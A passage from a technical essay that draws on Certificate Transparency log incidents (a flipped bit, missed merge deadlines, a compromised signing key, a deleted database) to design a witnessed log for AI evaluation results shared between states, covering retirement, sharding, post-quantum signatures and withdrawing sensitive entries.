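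Most of these failures were accidents. In 2016, for example, an operator used a live log's key for a test log, which produced conflicting checkpoints just as a deliberate split view would. Ayer recommends that operators store the new checkpoint before they return a promise, keep the data in fixed files instead of a database, and use software that detects reused keys. He estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

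#### One wrong bit

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor computed a root from the first 65,569,149 entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and it didn't match the root DigiCert had signed. To find the cause, Ayer took the correct hash of entry 65,562,066, flipped each bit in turn, and found that one of the altered hashes was in the tree (*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, 2021). The bit had changed before DigiCert signed the root, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

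DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because it would have needed a certificate that matched the altered hash, which nobody can feasibly construct. It also couldn't sign a corrected root for the same tree size without creating a split view. The certificate was still readable, but Ayer told the operators' mailing list that nobody could check the log's promise to include it any more. Monitors also couldn't reproduce any later root from the entries.

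O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, but Chrome still retired the log.

A small evaluation log might survive a one-bit error in a hash. The institute could register the affected statement again, and the monitors could agree to use the wrong hash at that position. The exception would be safe because nobody could feasibly make two statements whose hashes differ by a single bit.

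#### Late entries

In October 2016 a few heavy users sent certificates to Google's Aviator log faster than it could add them. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016) reports that the merge delay rose from its usual 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours, exceeding the 24-hour limit. The entry numbers in the report show that about 183,000 entries were late, though all of them eventually reached the tree. While Google worked on the backlog, it closed one of the log's two submission channels for nearly five hours and the other for one hour, without telling anyone.

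Participants then debated whether one missed deadline should end a log. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team pointed out that the delay could have hidden a false certificate for only about two extra hours. Others feared that a zero-tolerance rule would discourage organisations from running logs. Ben Laurie, one of Certificate Transparency's designers, argued that a flooded operator has to break some rule, either by falling behind or by not responding. Sleevi replied that Chrome's policy allowed some downtime.

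A state could deliberately flood a rival's log with entries, so an evaluation log should limit how many each issuer may submit per day.

In July 2025, TrustAsia, a Chinese certificate authority, missed the deadline for adding entries to two of its logs at the same time. Ayer (2025) reported in *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* that an entry was still missing from one log's tree after nearly 44 hours. TrustAsia closed submissions 15 minutes after his email arrived. It blamed a surge in requests that had overwhelmed its database disks. Its alarms did not go off because the software was still adding entries, though too slowly, and the figures for the delay had stopped updating.

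Two logs from one operator can evidently fail together, so States A and B should avoid sharing a data centre or a cloud company.

An operator that issues receipts only after adding an entry can also be slow, but it has not signed a promise that could be used to prove the delay. In Ayer (2026), *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, log operators were still debating whether the times in the entries were enough to prove it. The institute could avoid this dispute by submitting the statement to both states' logs and comparing when it appeared in each.

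### How logs retire

Apple distinguishes three ways for a log to stop. A read-only log accepts no new entries but remains in good standing. A retired log's promises still count towards the required total if they were made before it retired, but a certificate also needs a promise from a log in good standing. A rejected log's promises do not count.

Browsers require promises from several logs, so a certificate keeps working when one of its logs retires. State C could likewise require receipts from both State A's and State B's logs, so that a result stays valid if one log retires. If both logs are due to retire, the institute should register the result again in a newer log.

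Google's Aviator log had a more orderly shutdown than Yeti 2022. Sleevi (2016), in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, announced that Chrome would not disqualify Aviator for one incident, but Google agreed to freeze it to avoid appearing to favour its own log. Google would publish a final checkpoint, and anyone could copy the log and serve inclusion proofs from it. The signing key still existed, so Google could in theory have signed new promises, but Chrome would treat any promise for an entry missing from the final tree as a split view.

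### A stolen log key

In May 2020 an attacker broke into the servers behind DigiCert's CT2 log through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote that the attacker probably hadn't noticed the signing key, but DigiCert couldn't rule out theft, so it assumed the key had been stolen. He proposed distrusting everything after the last good checkpoint, dated 2 May. Chrome chose a cutoff about a day later, when the log became read-only.

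*Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that an earlier cutoff would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, because every certificate also needed a promise from a healthy log. Rejecting the log completely would have broken millions of certificates. An evaluation log would have only a few results from the day in doubt, so it should use the earlier cutoff and have the issuers register those results again.

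Someone who steals an evaluation log's key still can't forge a score, because that needs the institute's signature, and can't get seven witnesses to accept a second history. But the thief can get the witnesses to sign a tree with junk entries. The witnesses will then refuse the operator's next checkpoint because it conflicts with the thief's, so the operator will know that someone else has the key.

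The recovery could go like this:

1. The operator closes the log and announces the theft in the other state's log.
2. The witnesses stop signing and agree on the last checkpoint from before the theft.
3. The operator opens a new log with a new key and records that checkpoint as its first entry.
4. Issuers register any later results again, and the operator issues fresh receipts for the older ones.

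SCITT would also let the operator roll the old log back to a point before the theft, but witnesses would refuse to sign the resulting smaller tree.

### A lost database

On 28 September 2022, engineers at DigiCert were preparing to move the Yeti logs to new servers when someone sent a delete command to all the old and new servers, erasing the databases. Rowley (2022), in *Yeti CT log database issue*, reports that DigiCert restored the nearly empty logs for 2024 and 2025 within hours. The restored 2023 log was missing five certificates. DigiCert corrected it but kept it read-only. The second log for 2022, Yeti 2022-2, was too large to recover.

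The operator of crt.sh, a certificate search service, asked DigiCert to bring the dead log back long enough to copy it, because crt.sh's own copy was far behind. Google's mirror seemed to be behind too. Chrome retired both the 2022 and 2023 logs (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*). The 2025 log lasted until July 2025, when *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) reported unrecoverable errors in it too.

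A lost database is easier to repair than a wrong bit, provided that someone has every entry. The operator can load a copy from a government, even one it doesn't trust, compute the root and compare it with the last signed checkpoint. If the two match, the copy is complete and correct. At least three governments should therefore update their copies daily, on machines that the operator's staff can't reach with a single command.

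### Yearly shards and decades of retention

Certificate Transparency operators divide their logs into shards, each of which takes certificates that expire within a set period. System Transparency describes how sharding became compulsory for new logs to stop them from growing forever. Once all the certificates in a shard have expired, its operator can shut it down.

Starting a new shard each year would limit the damage from a stolen key or a corrupted bit, although an evaluation log is too small to need shards for storage. Each test should be recorded in the shard for the year it was registered, so that a test registered in December and finished in January has all its entries in one shard. The shard closes after the last deadline for its tests, and its final checkpoint becomes an entry in the next shard.

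Unlike certificates, evaluation results don't expire. A government may want to know in 2050 what testers knew about a model in 2026. An archive therefore needs the full statements, the salts, the witness lists and the release code with its build tools. To check old attestations, it also needs the chip makers' certificates. Once a year, someone should pick an old result at random and try to verify it using only the archive.

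Google said in *Upcoming CT Log Shutdown* (2016) that it would try to provide read-only mirrors of other operators' closed logs. Valsorda offered the archive of one of his own logs as a torrent, a download that many people can share, when the log closed in January 2026 (*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026). States A and B could similarly put copies of their archives in several national libraries.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

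A large quantum computer could forge the signatures that most logs use today, but it would not make SHA-256 collisions practical in the same way. The tree therefore remains sound, and the operator needs to protect only its root. The operator and the witnesses can cover every entry in an old shard by signing its final root with quantum-resistant keys before such a computer exists.

They also protect the institute's old signatures, provided the signed statements were logged. Someone might forge a statement in the institute's name in 2045, but couldn't place it in a tree that the witnesses signed in 2027. The same goes for old logged attestations, whose keys are built into chips and may be impossible to replace.

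During the switch to quantum-resistant signatures, new entries should carry both the old and new kinds, and readers should require both. If readers accepted either one, a forger would need to break only the weaker. IPng Networks already publishes two public keys for its testing witness, one of them for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature method.

A log's name should not depend on its key. As Laurie and colleagues explain, version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency identifies each log by an assigned number instead of a hash of its public key. It also takes its permitted algorithms from public registries, so new ones can be added.

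If SHA-256 weakened, the operator would have to rehash every entry with a stronger function. This would work only for entries whose contents still exist, so entries with sensitive contents should include hashes from two different functions from the start.

### When an entry contains a secret

Suppose the institute accidentally includes a working attack on hospital software in entry 3. State A demands that the operator delete it.

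If the operator removes all of entry 3, nobody can compute its leaf hash, d, and monitors can no longer reproduce the root. Replacing the entry with a blank changes d and every root computed since. The operator could delete the text and keep d, and the proofs for all the other entries would still work. But monitors would have no issuer, deadline or registration number for entry 3, and would have to trust the operator about what it said.

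The log should therefore never hold sensitive contents in the first place. Each entry contains the public fields and a salted hash of the rest, and a separate archive stores the contents and the salt. To withdraw the attack, the archives delete both, and the operator adds an entry:

```
  type              withdrawal
  withdraws         contents of entry 3
  reason            working attack on hospital software
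  approved by       State A, State B
  sealed copy       neutral archive, until 3 March next year
  replacement       entry 9, same result without the attack
```

Deleting the content changes no hashes, so all the proofs still work, and everyone can see that something is missing. The archives also have to delete the salt, because otherwise someone could guess the content and check the guess against the hash.

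Withdrawing an entry doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded. Monitors download new entries every day, and an attack that was public for an hour may already be on many computers. Before accepting an entry, the operator should check that its public fields contain only expected values. The archives could also hold back new contents for a day while both states look for secrets.

The institute could also withdraw a result to suppress a score of 31. The outcome, dates and hashes should therefore stay public even if the rest is withdrawn, unless the score was hidden from the start. If a hidden score is withdrawn without a replacement, State C should count the test as failed, as it would for an unopened commitment.
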